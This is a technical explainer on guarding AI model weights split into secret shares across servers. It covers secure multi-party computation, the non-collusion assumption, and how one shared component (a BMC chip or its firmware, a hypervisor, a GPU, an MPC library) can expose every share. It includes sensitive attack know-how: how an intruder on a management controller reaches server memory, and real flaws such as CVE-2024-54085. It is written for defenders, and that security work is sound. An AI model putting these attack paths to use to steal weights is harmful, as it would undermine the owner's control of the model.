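# Common-mode compromise of servers that hold secret shares of AI model weights

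## How secret-shared weights depend on servers being broken into separately

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it, whatever its developer intended. One defence is to split each weight into random-looking pieces, or shares, so that the machines serving users hold no whole copy. The model's owner gives each share to a different party, called a share holder, which stores it on its servers. The share holders then run the model together using secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let them compute on their shares without seeing the weights. An attacker needs a minimum number of shares, called the threshold, to reconstruct any weight.

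Secret sharing protects the weights only if attackers have to break into the servers separately. Suppose every share holder has bought the same model of server, and the small administrative computer on its board has a flaw. An attacker who can exploit the flaw on one server can probably exploit it on all of them, collect the shares and add them together to recover the weights. This is a common-mode compromise, in which one flaw, key or implant gives an attacker access to several share holders because they use the same component or design.

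### Splitting a weight into shares

An owner can split a weight of 7 into three shares using arithmetic modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit of every result. The owner draws two random digits, say 3 and 9, and then chooses 5 as the third because 3 + 9 + 5 = 17, whose last digit is 7. Holder A gets the 3, B the 9 and C the 5.

An attacker who reads the shares of A and B knows that they add up to 12, so the weight is 2 if C's share is 0, 3 if it is 1, and so on through all ten digits. The owner drew the 3 and the 9 without looking at the weight, so they would have been just as likely with any other weight. An attacker who holds C's share and one other is no better off, because the owner drew the missing digit at random. Faster computers do not help, since two shares contain no information about the weight.

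Practical systems do this with larger numbers. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, calculate modulo 2^64. They turn fractions into whole numbers by multiplying by 2^16 and rounding, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. Each share takes up 64 bits even if the original weight took up 16, so each holder stores a file several times the size of the model.

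The additive sharing just described needs every share, so if C's disk fails and nobody has a backup, the weights are lost. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method in which any k of n shares are enough to recover the secret, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. For a threshold of two, the owner picks a straight line whose height at x = 0 is the weight. If the weight is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4, working modulo 11 (the method needs a prime), the shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 4 and 8. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the weight. A single share reveals nothing about the weight, because exactly one line runs through that point and each of the eleven possible weights, and all eleven lines are equally likely. Higher thresholds use polynomials of degree k − 1.

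Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for keeping cryptographic keys. If any three of five shares can recover the key, it survives the destruction of two shares, and a thief who reads two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it. Adding holders while keeping k fixed makes outages less harmful but gives a thief more places to steal shares from.

The developer who trained the model normally splits the weights into shares, and must have the complete weights to do so. *Full Design of Dependable Third Party Services* (Cachin, Kursawe and Poritz, 2002) describes a comparable design for a certification authority, in which an administrator generates the secret key on one central server and carries a file to each of the others, by floppy disk if necessary. Secret sharing does not protect the machine that splits the weights, the training cluster, old checkpoints or backups, so a thief who gets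 into any of these does not need the shares.

### Multiplying a shared weight matrix by an input

A layer of a neural network multiplies a grid of weights, the weight matrix, by a list of input numbers. Let one row of the matrix contain the weights 7 and 4, and let the input be 2 and 3. The correct result is 7×2 + 4×3 = 26, or 6 modulo 10. The holders have 3, 9 and 5 as shares of the 7, and 8, 1 and 5 as shares of the 4. Each multiplies its own pair by the input:

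- A gets 3×2 + 8×3 = 30, last digit 0.
- B gets 9×2 + 1×3 = 21, last digit 1.
- C gets 5×2 + 5×3 = 25, last digit 5.

These results add up to 6. No server sent a message or had access to a weight. The same method works for a full matrix, row by row.

The shortcut works only if every holder is allowed to see the input. Users' prompts are often private, and after the first layer the inputs depend on the weights, so a holder who saw enough of them could solve for the weights. The input therefore has to be split into shares as well, and the product then contains terms such as A's share of the weight times B's share of the input, which neither A nor B can calculate alone.

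The usual remedy is a Beaver triple, which is three secret-shared numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a×b. Suppose a = 4, b = 9 and c = 36, which is 6 modulo 10. To multiply the weight 7 by the input 2, the holders pool only their shares of two differences, d = 7 − 4 = 3 and e = 2 − 9 = −7, which is 3 modulo 10. Both differences look random because a and b are random. Each holder then calculates its share of c + d×b + e×a + d×e. The total is 6 + 27 + 12 + 9 = 54, which is 4 modulo 10, the same as 7×2 = 14.

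Pentyala and colleagues have a dealer make the triples. The dealer is a separate party who must be honest and must not collude with either server. An attacker who breaches the dealer and a single share holder can recover the weights, whatever the threshold, by adding the dealer's value a to the difference d that every holder sees. If a = 4 and d = 3, the weight is 7. Lindell (2021), in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, describes an alternative for Shamir shares in which every holder contributes its own random values and no one knows their sum.

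The protocol also restricts the choice of threshold. Multiplying two Shamir shares doubles the degree of the underlying polynomial, and the holders need enough shares to reduce it again. The classic protocol in Lindell's review therefore tolerates only a minority of corrupted holders, one out of three or two out of five. Protocols on additive shares protect the secret unless an attacker obtains every share, but they can't continue if any holder stops working.

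Existing research code may not keep the weights secret by default, so anyone building on it needs to check. Pentyala and colleagues treat the weights as public, but also support secret weights with more overhead. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) describes a two-server system whose weights are also public unless the user chooses otherwise. Speed is another obstacle. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites about five minutes per generated word fragment for the first MPC run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

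### The non-collusion assumption

Secret sharing protects weights split k of n only if no single party or attacker obtains k shares from the same refresh period. This is the non-collusion assumption. A refresh period ends when the holders replace all shares with new random ones of the same weights. If a dealer makes the triples, the assumption also requires that nobody obtains both the dealer's random numbers and any one holder's data.

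Security proofs assume this condition. In Lindell's notation, t is the largest number of parties that an adversary may corrupt, and the guarantee holds whichever t parties are corrupted. The proof takes t as given and does not estimate how probable t + 1 corruptions are, or whether the second corruption becomes easier once the first has succeeded.

Researchers mostly defend the assumption by pointing to the operators' motives. In *Silent Guardians*, Li and Zhang (2026) use two servers to evaluate a provider's secret decision tree. They suggest running the servers on independent clouds such as AWS and Azure, which are unlikely to collude. *MORSE* (2024) argues that a cloud company that showed its shares to a rival would give the rival evidence for a privacy lawsuit and a chance to take its customers.

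These are decent arguments against conspiracy, but an intruder can enter both clouds through the same flaw while both companies remain honest and unaware. *P2RAG* (Ming, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats a more relevant point from Microsoft researchers, that separate attackers who break into separate systems may be unable to coordinate. That argument covers two attackers with one share each, but not a single attacker who uses the same exploit on both systems.

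*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) includes independence in its definition of distributed-trust systems, describing them as secure up to a given number of "independent corruptions". In its example, a developer rents virtual machines from several cloud companies and puts one share on each. Anyone who steals the developer's login has every share, because that login administers all the machines. The paper proposes letting users audit the code on each server, but acknowledges that this does not protect against a bug in code that all the servers run.

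Cryptographers can describe such dependence with an adversary structure, which lists the sets of parties that an attacker may compromise together. Cachin and colleagues point to these structures because a simple count of failures works for independent faults "but not for maliciously induced faults". If servers A and B use the same management controller and C does not, the list contains {A, B} and {C}. A two-out-of-three threshold then does not protect against a flaw in that controller, because A and B together hold enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

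The list also shows which repairs can work. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, 1999) reports an earlier result for intruders who only read data: the holders can compute any function, without relying on hard mathematical problems, exactly when no two sets on the list together include every holder. Here {A, B} and {C} include all three holders, so the condition fails. Adding a fourth holder with different equipment fixes this, provided that the owner also redistributes the shares so that A and B together can't reconstruct the weights. The owner could instead require all three shares for reconstruction, but computing on the weights would then need a dealer or stronger cryptographic assumptions. If one flaw exposes every holder, the list contains the set of all holders, and no way of dividing the weights protects them.

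### Three ways to lose a server, and what each costs

A random failure, such as a dead disk or a power cut, makes a share unavailable without revealing it to anyone, and redundancy handles this well.

In an independent compromise, an attacker breaks into one holder using a method that does not work on the next, such as a password that only the first holder's staff used. Each further share takes new effort and brings a new risk of discovery, so the threshold protects the weights as intended.

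Common-mode compromise removes the extra work of breaking into each server separately. If two holders each have a 1 percent chance of being breached in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached that year is 1 in 10,000. If every breach comes from a flaw that the two have in common, and the attacker always uses it on both, the chance is 1 in 100. The breaches need not be simultaneous. *Distributing Trust on the Internet* (Cachin, 2004) describes a mobile adversary that moves from server to server until it has controlled each of them at some time. Refreshing the shares defeats this attacker only if getting through all the servers takes longer than the interval between refreshes, and an exploit that works on every server shortens that time.

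The damage also depends on which property fails. Lindell separates privacy from the correctness of results and from their delivery. For model weights, privacy matters most because its loss cannot be repaired. An operator can restart a service after an outage, or replace a lost share from the others if the threshold allows it. Wrong outputs can do harm before anyone notices them, but the holders can repair the fault and run the calculation again. Li and Zhang attach a check value to each result so that the client can detect tampering by one server. But once an attacker has a threshold of shares from the same edition, a refresh only gives the legitimate holders new shares of weights that the attacker already has.

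An adversary can steal the weights by reading everything on k of the servers that hold shares, without making any of them misbehave. Fitzi and colleagues call this passive corruption, and call it active corruption when the adversary also takes control of the machine. Even elaborate checks against cheating in the protocol do not prevent theft by passive corruption.

Such checks still matter below the threshold. Pentyala, Ma, Ming and their colleagues all prove security against semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol and only try to learn from what they see. An intruder who controls a server can send altered messages, and the semi-honest proof then doesn't cover even one breached server. Lindell considers the semi-honest model often insufficient today. If outsiders may break into the servers, a builder should want a protocol proven secure against malicious parties, even though it is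 less efficient.

### The layers of a GPU server

A share holder's server consists of layers from many suppliers, and most of these layers can read the share at some point. The table lists the layers from the chips to the application.

| Layer | What it does and what it can read |
|---|---|
| Main processor | It runs the instructions of every program and works on their data unencrypted. |
| GPU | It does the matrix arithmetic and keeps the holder's shares of weights and intermediate results in its own memory. |
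| Memory, drives and connections between chips | They store and carry the share, which anyone who taps them can read unless the hardware or software encrypts it. |
| Network card | It carries the messages between share holders and can often read main memory directly unless the processor restricts it. |
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | This small computer on the board administers the server even when the main processor is off, and by changing what the server starts up with it can gain access to data loaded later. |
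| Firmware | This software, stored in a device, runs before or beneath the operating system and, on the main board, can read most of what the software above it handles. |
| Hypervisor | It divides one physical machine into separate virtual machines and can read the memory of each unless the processor encrypts it. |
| Operating system and drivers | They can read the memory of ordinary programs, and the GPU driver moves the share to and from the GPU. |
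| MPC program and its libraries | They handle the share unencrypted, along with the random masks and the messages from other holders. |

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that reduces the number of parties who can read a program's data. It isolates and encrypts the program's memory against the machine's operator, including the operator's hypervisor and, in some designs, the operating system. It usually also provides attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code it is running. The TEE doesn't protect data that leaves it. *SpliTEE* (2026) treats work inside the TEE as hidden from the service provider and everything on an ordinary GPU as visible. A holder who needs the GPU for speed therefore has to check whether the GPU has such protection too.

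TEEs can also be the flaw that the servers share. Dauterman and colleagues warn that relying on a single type of secure hardware creates a central point of attack, and they cite a long series of published attacks on Intel's SGX. They recommend that different parties use different types. Ming and colleagues give the messaging service Signal as a working example. Its system for recovering users' secrets combines TEEs from different platforms so that its security does not depend on one manufacturer.

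## Listing the components that share holders have in common

To tell whether one flaw would expose several share holders, an owner has to list the components in each holder's servers and compare the lists. Each list has to name the company that designed each part, because products with different names can share parts. Servers from two brands can have the same management chip, and two clouds can run hypervisors derived from the same code.

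### Recording every layer

Each holder fills in its own list, since only its staff can open the machines. They record four facts about every layer:

- the maker, meaning whoever designed the part or wrote the code
- the exact version, including the version of any firmware inside the part
- the signing key that the part trusts when it accepts new software
- the update source, meaning the site or person that supplies new versions

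The owner can use the maker and version to identify which holders a newly discovered flaw affects. The signing key needs its own entry because anyone who steals it can produce updates that every part trusting it will install. Two products that trust the same key therefore count as one component for this purpose, even if they have no code in common. A shared update source creates a similar risk. If A and B both install whatever driver appears on one website, an attacker who controls the site and can get past the signature check can compromise both.

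| Layer | What to record | Where a common origin can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Chip designer, model and firmware | Different server brands buy the same GPU board. |
| Processor | Designer, model and microcode (its internal, updatable instructions) | Different models can have the same core design. |
| BMC | Chip and firmware, as two separate entries | A server brand may put its own name on another company's firmware. |
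| Network card | Controller chip and firmware | The brand on the card may not be the maker of the chip. |
| Hypervisor | Kernel part and device-emulation part, separately | Clouds give their own names to modified open-source code. |
| Drivers | Version and signing certificate | The GPU's maker usually supplies the driver too. |
| Compiler | Version, and who ran it | One build server may compile the program for every holder. |
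| MPC library | Version, and every library that it calls | Rival MPC libraries may call the same cryptographic library. |
| Random number source | Hardware generator, operating system generator and library | All three may draw on one processor instruction. |

Much of the work is tracing rebranded parts. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) reports figures from the market research firm IDC showing that contract manufacturers selling directly to customers took 53.9 percent of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 13.4 percent for Dell, the largest brand. Two cloud providers that each describe their servers as their own design may have bought them from the same factory. A holder can compare the label with the markings on the chip, the vendor number that a card reports to the operating system, and the names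 and certificates inside the firmware file. If these disagree, the entry should name the company identified by the chip or firmware file.

Software needs to be listed in the same way. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends pinning each code dependency to a specific version and checking its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. It also warns that precompiled programs for accelerators may contain malicious code. Comparing hashes can prove that two holders run the same file but can't rule out shared bugs, because a program recompiled from the same source code has a new hash but keeps its bugs.

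A holder that rents its servers often can't inspect them and has to ask the cloud company what components they use. If the company doesn't answer, the safest entry is "unknown", and the owner should treat that component as shared with every other holder until someone shows otherwise.

The cloud company also needs its own row, because its administrators and their login systems can reach every machine it rents out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power for AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Share holders that are separate businesses could easily be customers of the same cloud company. If a dealer makes the Beaver triples, it gets a column like any holder. An attacker could use the finished inventory to see which flaw would be most useful, so the owner should keep the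 inventory secret.

### How concentrated each layer is

Nvidia designs most of the chips that do AI calculations. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100 equivalents, or 65.5 percent of the total for five designers. An H100 equivalent is the specified peak calculating speed of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and Huawei with 132,000. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same unit and covers the same five designers, gives most of its estimates an error range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

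If three share holders each picked a chip designer at random, in proportion to those shipments, there would be a 28 percent chance that all three picked Nvidia and an 86 percent chance that at least two picked the same designer. Real buyers do not choose at random, but the calculation suggests that three holders would rarely end up with three different designers unless somebody arranged it.

Renting from different clouds does little to stop share holders from depending on the same chip supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, mostly in TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself. Nvidia had supplied most of the capacity at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Together, the five companies owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most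 compute*. A holder could avoid Nvidia by renting TPUs, but until 2026 only Google bought them directly, so the holder normally had to accept Google as its operator too. Custom chips such as TPUs are becoming more common. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that systems with custom chips will make up 27.8 percent of AI server shipments in 2026.

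Server processors look more varied. Stolarski and colleagues attribute 44.8 percent of server revenue to machines without x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make, but that figure is based on the price of the whole server, including any GPUs. Nvidia also designs a non-x86 processor, Grace, so a holder that moves away from Intel and AMD may end up buying both its processors and its GPUs from Nvidia. Nvidia also sells network cards and supplies the driver and usually the compiler for its GPUs, so it can account for five of the components in a holder's inventory.

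The market for baseboard management controllers (BMCs) is at least as concentrated as the market for AI chips. Aspeed, a Taiwanese company, had 70 percent of the world market for BMC chips in late 2024, according to Taipei Times (2024), and DIGITIMES still described it as dominant in March 2026. Liu (2026) reports that its competitor Nuvoton expects faster growth in 2027 as new customers, including cloud companies, start mass production. MarketPublishers (2026) also lists several Chinese makers, including HiSilicon, Loongson and Phytium.

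A holder may own far more BMCs than it expects. Aspeed told Taipei Times (2025) that a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips typically contains 71 BMCs, compared with 15 in a rack of H100s. An inventory that lists one BMC per rack would miss nearly all of them. The firmware needs its own entry because it often comes from a different company than the chip. AMI sells its MegaRAC firmware to many server makers, and other server makers adapt the open-source OpenBMC, so servers from two brands can share only the BMC chip or only its firmware.

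Most large clouds other than Microsoft's use KVM, the hypervisor code in the Linux kernel. Packt's *What Linux virtualization offers you in the cloud* lists Google Cloud as a user of KVM, and Amazon as a user of both KVM and Xen, an older hypervisor. Microsoft's Azure runs on the company's own hypervisor, Hyper-V, according to vInfrastructure.

The word "KVM" is too coarse for an inventory, however, which needs a separate entry for each part of the hypervisor. Amazon's current hypervisor, Nitro, uses KVM's core module but leaves out many of the programs that normally go with it, such as the device emulator QEMU (Gregg, 2017, *AWS EC2 Virtualization 2017*). AWS's *The Nitro System journey* calls it a custom, minimized hypervisor. AWS has since added a purpose-built component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, to keep customers' virtual machines apart, and says that it proves this isolation mathematically.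 A bug in QEMU would affect a typical KVM server but not Nitro, while a bug in KVM's core might affect both.

The hypervisor also needs its own row, separate from the processor. In July 2026 a researcher published a KVM flaw, Januscape, that lets code inside a virtual machine corrupt the host's memory. *Januscape* (Paganini, 2026) describes it as the first publicly documented attack of this kind on KVM that works on both Intel and AMD. Two holders that had chosen different processors for safety could still both have had this flaw.

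### The hardware in current prototypes

Research prototypes are less varied than the market. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the AI chips that research papers mention in 2026. FuseFSS, the two-server system that Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, is typical. Each party had an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPU, and both used AMD EPYC 9654 processors, CUDA 13.0 (Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs) and the same MPC program. A suitable flaw in any of these could have let an attacker read both shares.

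The experiment was meant to measure speed, and identical machines are a sensible choice for that. But a builder who copies the setup to get the same speed also copies the components the machines have in common.

FuseFSS took 1.1 seconds to run GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on an input of 128 tokens (word fragments), and 5.1 seconds to run the larger GPT-Neo. LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, took 5.6 seconds for 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds for 64. The largest model tested, LLaMA-3.1-8B, took 10.6 seconds for 64 tokens and used 160 gigabytes of single-use random material. Both servers were allowed to see the weights in these tests, and hiding the weights would take more time.

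Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights, or 125 times as many as the largest model in the FuseFSS tests. The times in those tests would not necessarily grow by the same factor, because Kimi K2 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Still, FuseFSS is far from being able to serve a frontier model.

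The system becomes slower still when the servers are far apart, as they would be if the owner chose share holders in different countries, under different operators. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base, a small language model, and estimated that over real networks it would take 3.4 seconds on a fast local connection and 9.9 seconds on a slower one where a message and its reply take 4 milliseconds. The two estimates imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. If each round took 30 milliseconds because the holders were farther apart, the waiting alone would take about 33 seconds.

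Ma and colleagues also tried other secure inference programs on their hardware, with poor results. BOLT and BumbleBee ran only on the main processor and took about five minutes for a BERT model. A third program, SHAFT, did not run because its CUDA support was incompatible with their GPU. A share holder that wants an accelerator from another company will therefore probably have to port the software, and the ported version may still contain most of the original code.

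### Finding the cut sets

A cut set is a set of components that gives an attacker a threshold number of shares only if the attacker compromises every component in it. An attacker needs three separate successes to compromise a cut set of three components, but if the set has only one, a single flaw in that component can lead to a common-mode compromise.

In the following example, A, B and C each hold one share, and an attacker needs all three. A real inventory would have many more rows.

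| Layer | Holder A | Holder B | Holder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia | AMD |
| BMC chip | Nuvoton | Aspeed | Aspeed |
| Hypervisor | KVM | Hyper-V | Xen |
| MPC library | Library 1 | Library 1 | Library 1 |

This inventory assumes that a flaw in any of these components lets the attacker read the share on every server that uses that component. This is pessimistic, because the attacker would need some access to the machine first to exploit many flaws, but it is the right starting point.

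The owner lists which holders an attacker could open by compromising each component. Compromising Nvidia's GPU opens A and B, compromising Aspeed's chip opens B and C, and compromising Library 1 opens all three. Compromising any other component opens only one holder. Library 1 is therefore the only component that an attacker could use on its own to break the scheme. Using different hypervisors on the holders does not protect them against a bug in Library 1.

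Now suppose that B switches to Library 2 and C to Library 3, written by other teams but following the same protocol. No single component opens all three holders any more, but seven pairs do:

- A flaw in Nvidia's GPU gives the attacker A and B. C then falls to a flaw in Aspeed's chip, AMD's GPU, Xen or Library 3, which makes four pairs.
- A flaw in Aspeed's chip gives the attacker B and C. A then falls to a flaw in Nuvoton's chip, KVM or Library 1, which makes another three.

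The two components in a pair can come from different layers, so someone who checked one layer at a time would see two GPU designers and two BMC makers and might conclude that each layer was safe. All seven pairs include Nvidia's GPU or Aspeed's chip, so these are the next parts to replace. Giving B either a GPU from a third designer or a BMC chip from a third maker would reduce the number of pairs to four. Making both changes would eliminate all the pairs, so the attacker would need at least three flaws.

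The number of cut sets does not measure risk, because a system with seven pairs of well-tested components may be safer than a system with one pair of neglected ones.

If the owner instead chooses a threshold of two out of three, Library 1, Nvidia's GPU and Aspeed's chip in the original table can each break the scheme alone. Using three different libraries removes only Library 1 from this list, because Nvidia's GPU still opens A and B, and Aspeed's chip still opens B and C. There are also 21 pairs of components that break the scheme together, such as KVM at A with Hyper-V at B.

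Any component that k or more holders have in common is a cut set by itself. When all three shares are necessary, two holders may have a component in common, because compromising it alone does not break the scheme. With a threshold of two, no two holders may have any component in common, so the owner needs three different products in every layer. If three holders picked BMC chips at random from a market where 70 percent of the chips are Aspeed's, at least two would have Aspeed chips 78 percent of the time.

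A dealer adds cut sets that are easy to overlook, because an attacker then needs to compromise only the dealer and one holder. Suppose the dealer in the example runs KVM. A is the only holder that also runs it, so a KVM compromise would not expose enough holders to meet either threshold. But it would expose both the dealer and A, so compromising KVM alone would break the scheme.

The same method works for a real inventory, but it needs a computer because a list of 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A short script can take each combination, merge the lists of holders that its components give access to, and check whether the attacker would have enough shares. It should start with single components and discard any larger set that contains a cut set it has already found. The owner should run it again whenever a holder changes a component or installs an update, because the change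 may leave two holders with the same version of a library.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

Suppliers increasingly provide a bill of materials, which lists the parts of a device or the libraries in a program. It is a good source for the inventory, but it normally lists components by product name, so it does not show that some components with different names have a common origin.

Chip makers often use circuit designs that they did not create. ASPEED (2026) advertises products with Caliptra 2.x, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware before it starts. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started the project so that different chips could use the design. A flaw in Caliptra's design could therefore affect one holder's BMC and another's GPU, even though a bill of materials would list them as unrelated chips. Nvidia's Grace and Amazon's Graviton4 processors both use Arm's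 Neoverse V2 core. The Machine Behind AI's *Chip Design* lists Broadcom as the design partner for both Google's TPU and Meta's MTIA, so those chips may also share circuits. Only the companies can confirm this, so the owner should ask them before counting the chips as independent.

Different software products can also share code. Cloud Hypervisor is a program that creates virtual machines on top of KVM. According to an account quoted in *Cloud virtualization* (Xuanwo, 2025), a large part of its code comes from Firecracker, Amazon's program for the same job. Alibaba, ByteDance, Microsoft and Tencent all support Cloud Hypervisor, though their main clouds don't necessarily run on it. If one holder used Firecracker and another used Cloud Hypervisor, their inventories would list different products, but their servers would have some of the same bugs.

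MPC programs have the same problem. Ma and colleagues built FuseFSS by replacing some of the protocols in an earlier system, Sigma, so the two programs can still share bugs in the parts of Sigma that FuseFSS kept.

The Januscape flaw had been in KVM since August 2010, so any product that copied the affected code in the following 16 years copied the flaw too. A holder with access to the source code can look for common ancestors in its version history. For closed products, tools that compare compiled programs can find long stretches of similar code, though they may miss heavily rewritten copies.

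Chips in different servers may also come from the same factory. Aspeed planned to have its AST2700 controller made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes Google's TPUs and GPUs for both Nvidia and AMD. A shared factory creates much less risk of joint compromise than a shared library, because most bugs come from a chip's design, and using the same factory does not put Aspeed's bugs in Google's chips. The factory matters mainly if somebody tampers with chips during production, and even then they would normally need a separate change for each design. The inventory should include the factory, but treating TSMC like Library 1 would make almost every arrangement look unsafe and hide the differences that an owner can change.

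Memory lies between these cases. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory in AI servers, and some weaknesses come from the way memory chips work, regardless of the server's processor. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. Two servers of the same model may also contain memory from different suppliers. Stolarski and colleagues report that buyers are securing components early because memory is scarce, and a manufacturer facing that scarcity may install whatever memory it can get. Holders should therefore read the memory maker and part number from each machine instead of copying them from the product's data sheet.

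## Checking management controllers and board firmware

Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) are a sensible place to start checking, because a few companies dominate the market and anyone who controls a BMC can often take over its server. The main board's firmware belongs in the same check, since it controls which operating system starts.

### What a BMC can do to its server

A BMC has its own processor, memory, storage and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the main processor does. According to *Lights Out*, Moore's August 2026 study of BMC security, a single login lets a user operate the server's keyboard and screen remotely, turn the power on and off, update firmware, and start the server from a disk image that the BMC presents as a USB drive.

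Without these functions, data centres would have to send a technician to the machine. But many of the functions are just as useful to an intruder. On Dell servers, for example, the BMC supplies small virtual disks during startup, and the main processor runs programs from them before it loads the operating system. An intruder who controls the BMC could replace those programs.

Some BMCs can also read and write a running server's main memory, and the operating system cannot detect this. In 2019, researchers used HPE's iLO 4 controller to read the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from the memory of a server it had locked.

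Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not remove an implant from the BMC, which keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate flash chip. Even a BMC firmware update may fail, because the old firmware carries out the update and reports the new version number, so an implant can fake both. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in HPE controllers that faked firmware updates and stayed in place.

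An intruder can also get into the BMC from the server. On many models, anyone with administrator rights in the operating system can add BMC accounts or replace the BMC's firmware through an internal connection that requires no password. If a holder rents whole machines, an earlier customer may have made such changes. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* describes how researchers from the firmware security company Eclypsium rented a server from IBM, put a backdoor in one of its controllers and let IBM reuse the machine for other customers. Such implants can persist from one tenant to the next, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

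### When an intruder on the BMC can reach a share

An intruder who only switches the server off causes an outage but learns nothing about the weights. To steal the share, the intruder has to restart the server with altered software or read its memory while it runs.

A restart needs no special hardware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a test in which company researchers changed the startup settings through the BMC's remote keyboard and got a command line on the server without a password. Secure Boot, which makes the main board's firmware start only software with a trusted signature, was turned off on the server. The researchers then found that the BMC could write to the chip containing that firmware, and confirmed that an intruder could turn off Secure Boot this way.

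This method exposes the share if the server decrypts and loads it automatically after a restart. It is much harder if a separate machine releases the decryption key only after checking an attestation of the software that the server started. The restart also interrupts the service, so the holder might catch the intruder if it withholds the key until someone has explained the interruption.

Reading memory leaves the service running, but whether it works depends on the BMC model and the server's settings. The 2019 work on iLO 4 accessed memory through a 16-megabyte window. A share of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 gigabytes at 64 bits per weight, more than 3,000 times the size of the window, but the key that decrypts the share on disk would easily fit. In a second version of the talk, also called *Lights Out*, Moore reports that HPE's iLO driver gives access to all of the server's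 memory.

Moore has had less success with Aspeed's chips, which are far more common. The AST2400 and AST2500 can reach only the lowest 4 gigabytes of main memory. They are also subject to the IOMMU, a part of the processor that limits which memory an attached device can use. On the newer AST2600, Moore found a way to write to memory but not to read it. These limits offer a holder only partial protection. An intruder who can change the main board's settings may be able to turn off the IOMMU at the next restart, and writing to memory may be enough to alter a running program so that it reveals the share.

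While the holders run the model, most of each holder's share is in GPU memory. The share usually passes through main memory first, and so do messages to other holders. A trusted execution environment that encrypts main memory would prevent the BMC from reading the data there, if the environment itself is sound.

### One flaw under several server brands

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. BMCs with this firmware accept certain requests from their own server without a login, and an attacker elsewhere on the network could disguise a request as one of these and create an administrator account. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* rates the flaw's severity at 10 out of 10 for a BMC reachable from the internet and 9.6 for one reachable only from a neighbouring network.

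Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in firmware from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, and estimated that more than a dozen manufacturers used the code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds Lenovo to the confirmed brands and lists Gigabyte, Huawei, Inspur and Nvidia among other users of AMI's BMC firmware. The storage company NetApp (2025) found the flaw in several of its devices.

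Suppose A has a Cray server from HPE, B a Lenovo and C an Asus, all running an affected version of MegaRAC. Although the servers come from three suppliers, compromising MegaRAC could expose every share. An inventory would reveal this shared dependency only if it listed firmware as well as brands.

Brand names can also suggest shared firmware where there is none. HPE's mainstream ProLiant servers use the company's own iLO firmware, while its Cray and Apollo lines use MegaRAC, according to Network World. SecurityWeek's list also includes Dell, but Dell says it was not affected because its servers use its own iDRAC controllers, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*.

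AMI could give its patch only to the server makers, and each of them had to build it into its own firmware, so the fixes arrived at different times. HPE had an update by 20 March, and Lenovo followed on 17 April. NetApp still described its advisory as interim on 9 April. Customers then had to take their servers out of service to install the update.

In March, Eclypsium knew of no attacks using the flaw. On 25 June, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, the first BMC flaw to be listed there. NIST's record gives US agencies until 16 July to deal with the flaw. It lists the affected versions as 12.0 up to but not including 12.7, and 13.0 up to but not including 13.5. A holder can check its own version against these ranges in minutes.

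To get every share, an attacker using this flaw would also have needed a network connection to each holder's BMC. If the holders kept their management networks closed and separate, the attacker would have had to get into each one individually. Many operators do not keep these networks closed, and Eclypsium found about 1,000 possibly vulnerable interfaces on the public internet.

### Moore's study of firmware from 40 vendors

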